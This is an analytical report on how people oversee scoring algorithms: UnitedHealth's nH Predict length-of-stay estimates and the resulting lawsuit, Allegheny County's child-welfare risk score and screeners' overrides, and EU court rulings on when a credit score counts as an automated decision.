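UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a planning aid. If a family knows roughly when a patient will come home, it can arrange home care or order safety equipment. Case managers may approve care, but only medical directors may deny it, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. In early 2026 the company had about 2,000 case managers and 122 medical directors, and new medical directors trained for eight to twelve weeks.

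Former employees confirmed some of this to STAT. Several thought the tool helped them understand a patient's condition and likely needs. One supported it because patients generally want to go home, where they run less risk of infection. Nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary. An estimate that prompts an early conversation about discharge can therefore be good for the patient.

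The claim that the tool plays no part in refusals is harder to accept. The medical director in Walter's case cited the estimate, although naviHealth later told STAT that it does not use the tool to make coverage determinations. Both can be true only if citing a number to support a decision does not count as using it. Tunheim also wrote in his opinion that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict". This may be his shorthand for a narrower denial, because the company's 2026 filing describes in detail how its case managers use the tool. In that filing, the company also says case managers have not used it since May 2023 for prior authorisation, the approval of care before it starts. This implies that they did so earlier, as two employees had told STAT.

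A doctor's signature does not guarantee that anyone weighed the relevant facts. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying for Judith Sullivan's care when she had a surgical wound that needed daily dressing changes and could not climb stairs. KFF Health News reported that neither her denial notice nor her nH Predict report mentioned the wound or the stairs. Her medical team kept her for another 18 days, and the bill came to $10,406.36. The medical director may have known about the wound and judged it unimportant, but the notice did not indicate this.

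Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. An insurer can meet that condition by having a physician sign the decision, so whether the patient gets the required individual assessment depends on what the physician does before signing.

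### How a target removes discretion

Under the written policy, a case manager who thinks a patient needs another week can authorise it. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth also expected case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days that the algorithm projected, and it lowered the figure to less than 1% for 2023. The company calculated the difference across all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm projected 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them.

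The two years' targets may not be strictly comparable, because the 2023 document included "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, and the 2022 document did not mention them. Counting them gives the case manager some slack, since a patient who leaves two weeks early offsets another who stays two weeks late. A patient who relapses and goes back to hospital may also improve the case manager's figures.

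Even so, a 1% margin is very small. One case manager interviewed by STAT had 27 patients. If the tool allots each patient 17 days, the total is 459 days, and the case manager may exceed it by about four and a half. If one patient then needs intravenous antibiotics for 16 days beyond the predicted date, as happened in a case that a nursing home association reported to the Senate, authorising those days would put the case manager 3.5% over, which exceeds both the new target and the old one. To get back under 1%, the case manager would have to cut more than eleven days from the other 26 patients' combined allotment. The case manager still has written authority to approve care, but using it for one patient creates pressure to refuse others.

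If the estimates are right on average, early and late departures should roughly cancel out across a company's hundreds of thousands of patients, but they can't be relied on to do so across 27. Suppose that individual stays vary around estimates that are accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 8 days. The total for 27 independent patients then has a standard deviation of 8 × √27, or about 42 days, and the chance of exceeding the projection by more than four and a half days is about 46%. A case manager who never shortened anyone's stay would miss the target nearly half the time by chance, and could avoid this only by managing patients towards the predicted date.

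So it matters whether naviHealth applied the target to individuals. A spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look into the reasons if case managers missed it, and would not apply it to an individual patient's care. But one internal presentation broke down case managers' results against the target month by month. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that her supervisor held her to 3% and then to 1%, and that the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals. Lynch had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her dismissal does not prove that missing the target alone could get someone fired. Other former case managers, however, described a similar threat of discipline.

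The target discourages case managers from using their power to approve more days. UnitedHealth's main defence, that doctors make every refusal and that it does not tie those decisions to a performance goal, overlooks this effect. When a case manager does not approve more days, the case goes to a doctor at a time that the estimate helped to set, with a file that the case manager assembled. The doctor can still approve them, but is now deciding whether to make an exception rather than whether to interrupt a patient's care. A training document encouraged case managers to see the decision that way too. If a nurse objected that a patient was not safe to leave, case managers were to reply that the projection came from comparable patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

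Case managers who pressed for more time often didn't get it. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians were cutting off coverage for patients the staff had marked as not ready to leave, including some on intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth said the company was not aware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, also thought that naviHealth's physicians knew little about his patients. Yet he often persuaded them to approve care, so they had discretion and used it at least sometimes.

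This arrangement lets the case manager and the physician each hold the other responsible. Lynch told angry relatives that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. A physician who signs can say that the case manager, who had spoken to the patient, did not authorise more days. Lynch's position partly resembled a moral crumple zone, because families directed their anger at her for decisions she could not make. She could, however, have asked for more extensions, at some risk to her job.

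Until November 2023, naviHealth also limited what case managers could approve. They had to send certain requests for admission to a nursing facility straight to a physician, including those from most permanent nursing-home residents and from people whose dementia affected their therapy. Two employees said that physicians usually refused these requests. The company disputed this and said that complex cases needed a doctor's expertise. It dropped the restrictions after concluding that nurses and therapists could handle more of the cases themselves. A rule that only doctors may deny requests protects patients less if the staff who know those patients best aren't allowed to approve them.

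According to press reports, doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, signed denials in batches with a system called PxDx. Their review became nominal for a different reason, which was lack of time. A doctor who signs sixty refusals in ten minutes has ten seconds for each, too little to read a patient's notes, however free the doctor is to disagree. An investigator could detect this by dividing the number of signatures by the hours worked, but might find nothing with the same calculation at naviHealth. Case managers there were also short of time, and one had as many as 40 patients in a single week, but they would have had to meet the target even with a whole morning to spend on one patient.

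### What the denial and appeal figures can prove

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a staff report in October 2024. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). This official finding carries more weight than an allegation, though the subcommittee's majority staff wrote it and no court has tested it. It also cannot isolate the tool's effect, because UnitedHealth's plans began using naviHealth's reviewers and procedures together with nH Predict in July 2019, and any of them could have raised the rate.

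Federal inspectors examined denials that Medicare Advantage insurers made in 2019 and found that insurers repeatedly went beyond Medicare's rules and applied their own criteria, STAT reported. This evidence covers the industry, not nH Predict in particular. But inspections have an advantage over counting appeals, because inspectors can examine refusals that patients never contested.

Expedited appeals to Medicare's contractors against the ending of rehabilitation services in Medicare Advantage plans rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022. Some of the increase must come from growing enrolment. According to federal records, insurers or independent reviewers eventually overturn most denials of skilled nursing care. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that over 90% of its denials and over 80% of its refusals of prior authorisation are reversed on appeal. They argue that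 the company therefore knew nH Predict was inaccurate.

A 90% reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials and 50 patients appeal, 45 successful appeals produce a 90% reversal rate, but nobody has examined the other 950 denials. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 4.5%, if all 950 were correct, to 99.5%, if all were wrong. To narrow this range, a reviewer would have to check a random sample of the 950. If 20 of 100 sampled denials were wrong, an estimated 190 of the 950 would be wrong, and the overall error rate would be about (45 + 190) ÷ 1,000, or 23.5%.

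The patients who appeal are not a random sample. Many probably have strong cases, or relatives with time to fight. Dolores Millam's daughter estimated that she made a hundred phone calls after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her mother's care. This selection would make the reversal rate on appeal higher than the error rate among all denials. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, so the uncontested mistakes could include the worst ones.

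One patient can also account for several appeals. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost the third, a reversal rate of 67%. He went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him back to the hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could restart its review. naviHealth said repeated denials can have good reasons, for example when a family has since installed a wheelchair ramp.

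A reversal may not show that the original denial was a mistake. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that get near the end of the appeals process to avoid a final decision. If so, some reversals reflect the company's legal tactics more than the merits of the case, which weakens the 90% figure as evidence about the tool. A failed appeal also does not reliably show that the denial was correct. Millam had broken her leg, and her doctor had ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but nH Predict estimated 15 days. She lost her first two appeals and left the nursing home with a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer must pay in full.

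If independent reviewers reject nine in ten of the decisions they see, a responsible insurer would want to check some of the others. naviHealth told STAT that it did not know its denial rates. Its supervisors tracked appeals, but in one meeting they presented them as tens of thousands of extra days of care, and Lynch's supervisor told her that she had too many appeals.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

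Patients and their families filed a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" (complaint, quoted in *AI-Generated Denials*, Columbia Law Review). None of them had completed all the levels of appeal, which the law normally requires before a patient can sue. In February 2025 Judge Tunheim excused them from this requirement. They had alleged that the company issued a new denial after each successful appeal and paid the claims that got near the end of the process. If so, hardly anyone could finish it. The judge had to assume at that stage that their allegations were true, so his ruling does not confirm them.

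Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth states in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The court can ask whether the company kept that promise without deciding how many days of care each patient needed.

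The case therefore centres on a sentence in a policy document, and much may depend on what counts as making a decision. If a physician's signature is enough, UnitedHealth could win by producing the signatures. If the sentence promises that someone will consider the patient and be free to reach a different conclusion, the targets and caseloads matter too. UnitedHealth has argued that the case should address only whether it used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse coverage, and has objected to requests for evidence beyond that question.

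Elkins rejected much of that objection in her order of 9 March 2026. She ordered UnitedHealth to produce its policies and training materials for nursing-facility claims back to 2017, along with documents on the purpose of nH Predict and on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of case managers and medical directors, and documents from the internal AI Review Board that oversaw the tool. It must identify the staff who took part in the decision to end coverage for each of 300 members of the proposed class. She also ordered it to disclose any cost savings it projected for this kind of care when it bought naviHealth.

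Elkins refused the plaintiffs the tool's source code, its data and the medical guidelines behind it, so they will find it harder to test whether the estimates were accurate. For the contract claims, though, the personnel records are probably better evidence. The code could show how the software arrived at 16.6 days for a patient like Walter, but not whether the medical director read her notes or what happened to case managers who asked for more time.

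The company obtained an extension to 29 April to produce the documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. In August, UnitedHealth Group again called the central allegation false in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) and asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which bars lawsuits that challenge rates a regulator has approved. It sought this defence because the plaintiffs had begun to explore whether it had misled the government when it bid for Medicare payments. Neither side had yet questioned a witness under oath about the facts.

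Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Her May timetable requires the plaintiffs to seek class certification by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because in September she asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

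## Allegheny County: from a risk score to a child-welfare investigation

Since August 2016, the child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate. The tool is a statistical model that scores reports of possible child neglect or maltreatment. The county willingly gave researchers records of how its staff used the tool and let them sit beside staff, whereas the patients suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get similar records. The three main studies of how staff used the scores draw on decisions from 2015 to 2018 and office visits in 2021, so they describe the tool as it was then.

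### From the phone call to the decision

A teacher or relative worried about a child calls the county's hotline. A call screener writes down the allegation and looks up the people involved in county records, which include earlier reports to child welfare, criminal history and mental health treatment. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations such as physical or sexual abuse, but allows it to dismiss reports of a more general risk of harm. The risk score can influence only how the county handles these more general reports.

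*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the version the county used until late 2018, which combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Each model gave the child a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5% of the ranking. A 20 meant that the child was among the 5% with the highest predicted risk, not that the outcome was certain.

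Staff saw a single number, the highest score that either model gave to any child in the referral. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and another scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15. The display labelled scores from 1 to 9 as low risk, 10 to 14 as medium and 15 to 20 as high.

Showing only the highest score makes high scores common. If scores were evenly spread, a single score would be 15 or more for 30% of children. Two children and two models produce four scores, and if these were independent, at least one would reach 15 in 76% of referrals (1 − 0.7⁴). A family's scores are related, so the real effect is smaller. Still, 58% of children in discretionary referrals were in the high band, according to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which repeats the first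 study's calculations with corrected county data.

A foster-care score of 18 or more for any child triggered a "mandatory screen-in" label, which made investigation the default. About a quarter of the children had this label. A supervisor could still override it but had to record the reasons. The screener could only make a recommendation. The supervisor also made the final decision in other discretionary referrals and could investigate or dismiss them whatever the score.

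Accounts differ on when the screener saw the score. Cheng and colleagues say the screener makes a recommendation before running the tool. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) lists the score among the information the screener uses to make that recommendation. The order matters because a recommendation written before the screener saw the score would record what they thought without it.

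A second version, introduced in late 2018, stopped using records of public assistance such as welfare benefits. It added birth records and the broad category of the allegation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the score estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

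For the first year and a half, the tool displayed wrong scores for some referrals because some database queries returned zero when the true count was higher. The model could therefore miss part of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 discretionary referrals and compared them with the displayed ones.

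Staff investigated referrals with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether the score was right, which they would not have done if they had simply followed the screen. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated referrals that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

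The human check protected families less well when the fault made scores too high than it protected children when the fault made scores too low. Staff were somewhat less likely to investigate cases labelled mandatory by mistake, but they still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear sign that staff recognised overestimates.

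Staff achieved this without ignoring the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. The investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% among cases that met the criterion for the mandatory label, and fell among those with low and moderate scores. The share of investigations that ended without services for the family dropped from 63% to 56%.

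The study mainly compares staff decisions with the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. Staff could see the records that the faulty queries had missed, so they may have put back information that the model was supposed to have. That is useful, but it does not show that they could recognise when a correctly calculated score was wrong about a particular child. The investigations provide some further evidence that staff had found families who needed help. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. However, another county employee decided whether to open each case, and no outsider checked those decisions.

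De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions probably helped: screeners could still consult the original records, and they had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. Newer screeners lack that practice. Lingwei Cheng found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without them. By 2021, four of the nine screeners studied by Kawakami and colleagues had never done the job without the tool. Following the score more closely doesn't necessarily make decisions worse, but the county can't assume that today's staff would catch a similar fault.

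### What the screeners knew

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six minutes each. The sample is small and comes from one office, but it includes reasoning missing from the decision records.

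In one case, the data behind a high score included information about a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The screener knew this and nothing else suggested immediate danger, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and staff sent the case for investigation.

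Screeners also considered who was calling and why. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly. The model counts these reports, so each one can raise the next score, even when a screener who has spoken to the family concludes that they are retaliation. The allegation categories in the model's second version captured little of this context, because a label such as "Parent/Child Conflict" covers both a dangerous home and an ordinary argument.

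Besides having different information, the screeners were judging whether the child was safe now or in the near future, while the score covered events over two years. One supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old reported only for skipping school. The family's history with public services may still produce a high score. A supervisor can dismiss that report without thinking the score is wrong, because a teenager can be safe this week and still be likely to enter foster care within two years.

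The county's managers had long objected to this focus on immediate safety. They reasonably argued that a caller may know very little and that the records may point to a danger the call does not reveal. The county had introduced the tool partly for such cases. But whether long-term risk justifies sending an investigator to a family today is a policy question. If managers think it does, they need to persuade or instruct their staff rather than just show them a score.

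### The price of disagreeing

The tool's designers wanted supervisors to write a reason for each override so that they would stop and think. Staff found this tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some reported apparent errors, received replies defending the score, and stopped sending comments.

An analytics team also discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Staff knew of no official limit comparable to naviHealth's 1% target, but they believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some said they had sent families for investigation against their own judgement. The caseworker who then visited the family could not see the score. One supervisor said that caseworkers complained about these investigations and that the decision was hard to explain to them.

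Supervisors nevertheless used their power to override the mandatory label. Figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues imply that staff dismissed 34% of the cases that had it. Cheng and colleagues put the share at 21% of children, but this is probably too low, because their original data seem to have included many families with open cases, whom staff had to investigate. Neither rate shows whether the overrides were right.

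### Whether the departures improved decisions

A person who departs from a risk score can correct the model's mistakes but can also add errors or prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention.

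To see whether something similar happened in Allegheny, Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with an imaginary policy of investigating every referral that scored 15 or more and dismissing the rest. They first reported a gap between Black and white children of 20 percentage points under that policy and 9 under the staff. Stapleton and colleagues recalculated the figures in April 2022, when the county supplied better data on which families already had open cases. These are the corrected shares of children in discretionary referrals who faced an investigation:

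| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Even after the correction, staff decisions produced less than half the gap that the score alone would have produced, so the central result held. Of the cut-offs that Cheng and colleagues tried, 15 gives nearly the widest gap for the score alone, but the staff's gap was narrower than the score's at every cut-off. However, the county never let the score decide alone, and the staff's gap was almost the same before they had a score. The staff kept the model's larger gap from reaching families, but these figures do not show that they reduced the gap that already existed.

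A smaller gap is not always better, either. If a larger share of the Black children in these referrals were in danger, equal rates of investigation would leave some of them unprotected. To settle this, researchers would need to know which decisions were correct. In the original data, the score alone was accurate for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the score was accurate for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

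Better data might not solve the problem, because of how accuracy had to be defined. An investigation counted as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a dismissal counted as correct if neither happened. But an investigation can lead to foster care, so the decision to investigate can help produce the outcome that makes it count as correct. The measure also treats screeners' decisions as predictions of foster care and new reports, when screeners were trying to judge whether the child was safe.

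The county commissioned its own evaluation from two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) counted a decision as accurate if an investigated child received further action or a dismissed child went two months without a new report. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the evaluation found that the tool improved accuracy for investigated children and may have slightly reduced it for dismissed ones. It also found that racial disparities narrowed in investigation rates but may have widened in accuracy.

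A newer study is more favourable to the tool. Rittenhouse and co-authors, whose paper was accepted for publication in May 2026, found that introducing the tool reduced the differences between Black and white children in both investigation decisions and removals from home. They also found signs that children of both races were better off. The study may not be fully independent. The paper is in the repository of Auckland University of Technology, which led the team that built the tool, and university repositories mostly hold their own staff's work.

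Workers can also use scores to correct their own judgment. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at a child-protection agency, found that access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations among children with low scores. The paper suggests that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. If so, a worker who dismissed every score because it leaves out context would lose a useful check on prejudice.

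The American Civil Liberties Union analysed the Allegheny tool in 2023. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the analysis found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher risk scores for households with disabled residents. The racial gap predates the tool, so the tool cannot be its only cause. The disability finding is harder to assess. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined staff overrides by race and neighbourhood poverty, and Cheng and colleagues examined them by race, but neither study tested whether staff made allowances when a disability had raised a score.

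Workers' own explanations also call for some caution. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and lacked context. The case of the jailed father shows that they can be right, but a caseworker can make the same argument about almost any score, even to defend a bad decision.

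*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) quotes an Allegheny worker who considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant to the present. That may be right about a parent who has since built a stable life, but if old convictions predict removal on average, a screener who always ignores them will make worse predictions. A screener's knowledge of the particular family, such as who lives in the home, is more valuable than a general belief about what matters.

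### Full documentation, poorly informed staff

Few public bodies have published as much about an algorithm as the county, which has released evaluations, an ethical review and its response to that review. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) covers the tool's data, its accuracy, whether it uses race, and the objection that it merely predicts the child-welfare system's own decisions. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, document the changes to the second version's predictors, target outcomes and screening policy.

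Kawakami and colleagues found that most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked. They recalled brief training, years earlier, in how to run it and view the score. One screener asked the interviewer which factors the tool used. The county had deliberately told staff little because it feared they would manipulate their entries to get the score they wanted. The fear had some basis, since one worker described holding back when entering allegations that might raise a score unfairly. But the methodology was already on the web, where any screener determined to manipulate the tool could read it, so withholding training mainly affected those who wanted to use the tool properly.

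The staff therefore taught themselves how the tool worked by betting on what a score would be and by running the tool with and without a relative to see how the number changed. Many of their conclusions were right, such as that earlier reports and younger children tend to raise the score. Others were wrong. Staff believed that larger families scored higher, but although more parents or alleged perpetrators raised the score, more children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then added new ones to a case and saw its score go up.

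Staff used these beliefs to judge whether a score was too high. More than two years after the county removed public assistance from the model, one supervisor still thought it raised scores. A supervisor who discounts a score for that reason is correcting an error that no longer exists. Screeners wanted the tool to show the main factors behind each score, which would help with this problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues had warned that such a display might have either exposed the fault in the scores or discouraged staff from checking the original records.

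The county's public descriptions of the score also differ on what it predicts. Its 2024 paper refers to removal by a judge. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, refers to the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Another of the department's pages refers to future involvement in child welfare. A parent can harm a child without the county ever learning of it, and a family can have years of contact with child welfare without losing a child. A screener who thinks the score predicts harm has more reason to treat an 18 as a warning of present danger than one who knows that it predicts a court's decision.

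### The tool in late 2026

Allegheny County was still using the tool at the end of October 2026, and its web page still described the score as a support for professional judgement. The page mentions no change to the model or the override rule since 2024. In May 2024, the county's Department of Human Services published a summary of a second evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, and the study by Rittenhouse and co-authors has since added to the evidence. But no later study has repeated the test with wrong scores. That test took place before the current version of the tool was introduced and before many of the current staff joined.

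The dispute over disability remains unresolved. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter hostile to such tools, reported in July that a federal discrimination inquiry begun in 2022 had produced no public findings. It also described a $6 million federal programme of grants for state, territorial and tribal agencies to pilot predictive tools, including at hotlines. An agency that used the money to copy Allegheny's model would still have to give its screeners access to the underlying records, time to read them and practice in deciding without a score.

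## The SCHUFA ruling: when a score counts as the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on a credit score calculated by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information. Lenders hardly ever overruled the score, whereas staff in Allegheny County often overrode high scores. The court held that when a lender relies this heavily on a score, the agency has already made the decision by calculating it.

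### The gap in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

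This rule seemed not to apply when a credit agency scores applicants and a lender decides on their loans, even if the score practically determines the result. The agency's computers produce the score without human help, but the agency does not refuse anyone a loan. The lender does refuse loans, but its refusal is not solely automated if an employee looks at the application first.

The woman in the SCHUFA case, whom the court calls OQ, met this problem when she tried to find out why a lender had turned her down. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected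 her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), five years after her complaint.

### How the court reasoned

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision". The court read the word broadly because, under the regulation's preamble, a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. It concluded that the result of a credit calculation could qualify. The second condition was met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate a person.

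The third condition depended on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU accepted this finding and held that such a score at least significantly affects the applicant. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that calculates it is making an automated decision.

The court also considered that treating the score as mere preparation for the lender's decision would leave OQ unable to get an explanation of it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The agency would not owe OQ that information, because it would not have made the decision. The lender might owe it but could not provide it, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores.

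Under this reasoning, a bank employee's approval of a refusal no longer takes the whole process outside Article 22, because the court looks for human involvement at the point where the agency produces the score, and there is none. The lender may still have duties of its own. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the obligation to comply falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender".

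A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog found it less clear that a SCHUFA score is a decision, and noted that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding to conclude that it is. This is the weakest part of the reasoning. In ordinary language a credit agency gives an opinion, and an opinion doesn't become a decision just because the listener always follows it. Under the ruling, an agency can also break the law because of how its customers behave. The court's best answer is that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 just by dividing the work between them.

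The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, and the only possible basis for one that the Wiesbaden court saw was a section of German data protection law. The court seriously doubted that this section qualified, because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but its interpretation of Article 22 binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

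### Three lenders with the same score

Suppose three lenders buy the same score, which runs from 0 to 100, and the agency describes anything below 50 as weak. Each lender receives 200 applications from people who score 45 to 49 and 200 from people who score 50 to 54. The figures are invented:

| Lender | Refused at 45–49 | Refused at 50–54 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 196 (98%) | 20 (10%) |
| B | 110 (55%) | 90 (45%) |
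| C | 190 (95%) | 180 (90%) |

At lender A, an employee signs every refusal, but a difference of a few points in the credit agency's score raises an applicant's chance of refusal from 10% to 98%. Because the score determines the outcome, the agency has made an automated decision and needs an exception that permits it, such as a suitable national law.

Lender B's staff read payslips, check rent payments and ask about old debts. A low score makes refusal somewhat more likely, but almost half the applicants who score below 50 still get a loan. The agency has probably not made a decision under Article 22, and B's staff would have to defend a refusal as their own.

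Lender C refuses 95% of applicants who score below 50, which sounds like "almost all cases", but it also refuses nearly as many just above 50, because few applicants in this range earn enough for the loans it offers. Its staff may barely look at the score. Counting only the refusals below 50 would make C look like A. Comparing applicants on either side of 50 shows the difference, provided they are otherwise similar.

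The court set no percentage, so a lender that refused 75% of low scorers and 30% of the others would be a hard case. The agency may not know which kind of lender it is serving, because it sends all three the same number. The agency could require customers by contract to weigh other evidence, but lender A could sign that contract and keep deciding as it did before. Under New York's hiring law, employers judge for themselves how much weight a score carries, whereas OQ could take that question to an authority and then to a court.

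Even an applicant who wins may have to deal with both the agency and the lender. A reviewer at the agency can correct a wrong entry, but only the lender can grant the loan, and its reviewer may be unable to explain the score.

### What the company must explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment was made, the agency replied that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. Yet the score it disclosed indicated that her credit standing was very good.

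The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that CK won in the national courts but gained little from it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had not given her meaningful information. She then asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the agency comply. The city refused because it considered that the agency had told her enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

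CK challenged the refusal, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the data the agency had used, its mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her on each factor. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores produced with the same rule over a year, so that she could check the information it gave her.

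The CJEU held instead that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets that standard. The agency cannot refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell a customer that her score was 46, that the operator required 50, and that three years at her current address instead of eight months would have raised her score to 53. If CK's real score differed from the one the agency disclosed, the agency also had to explain the difference.

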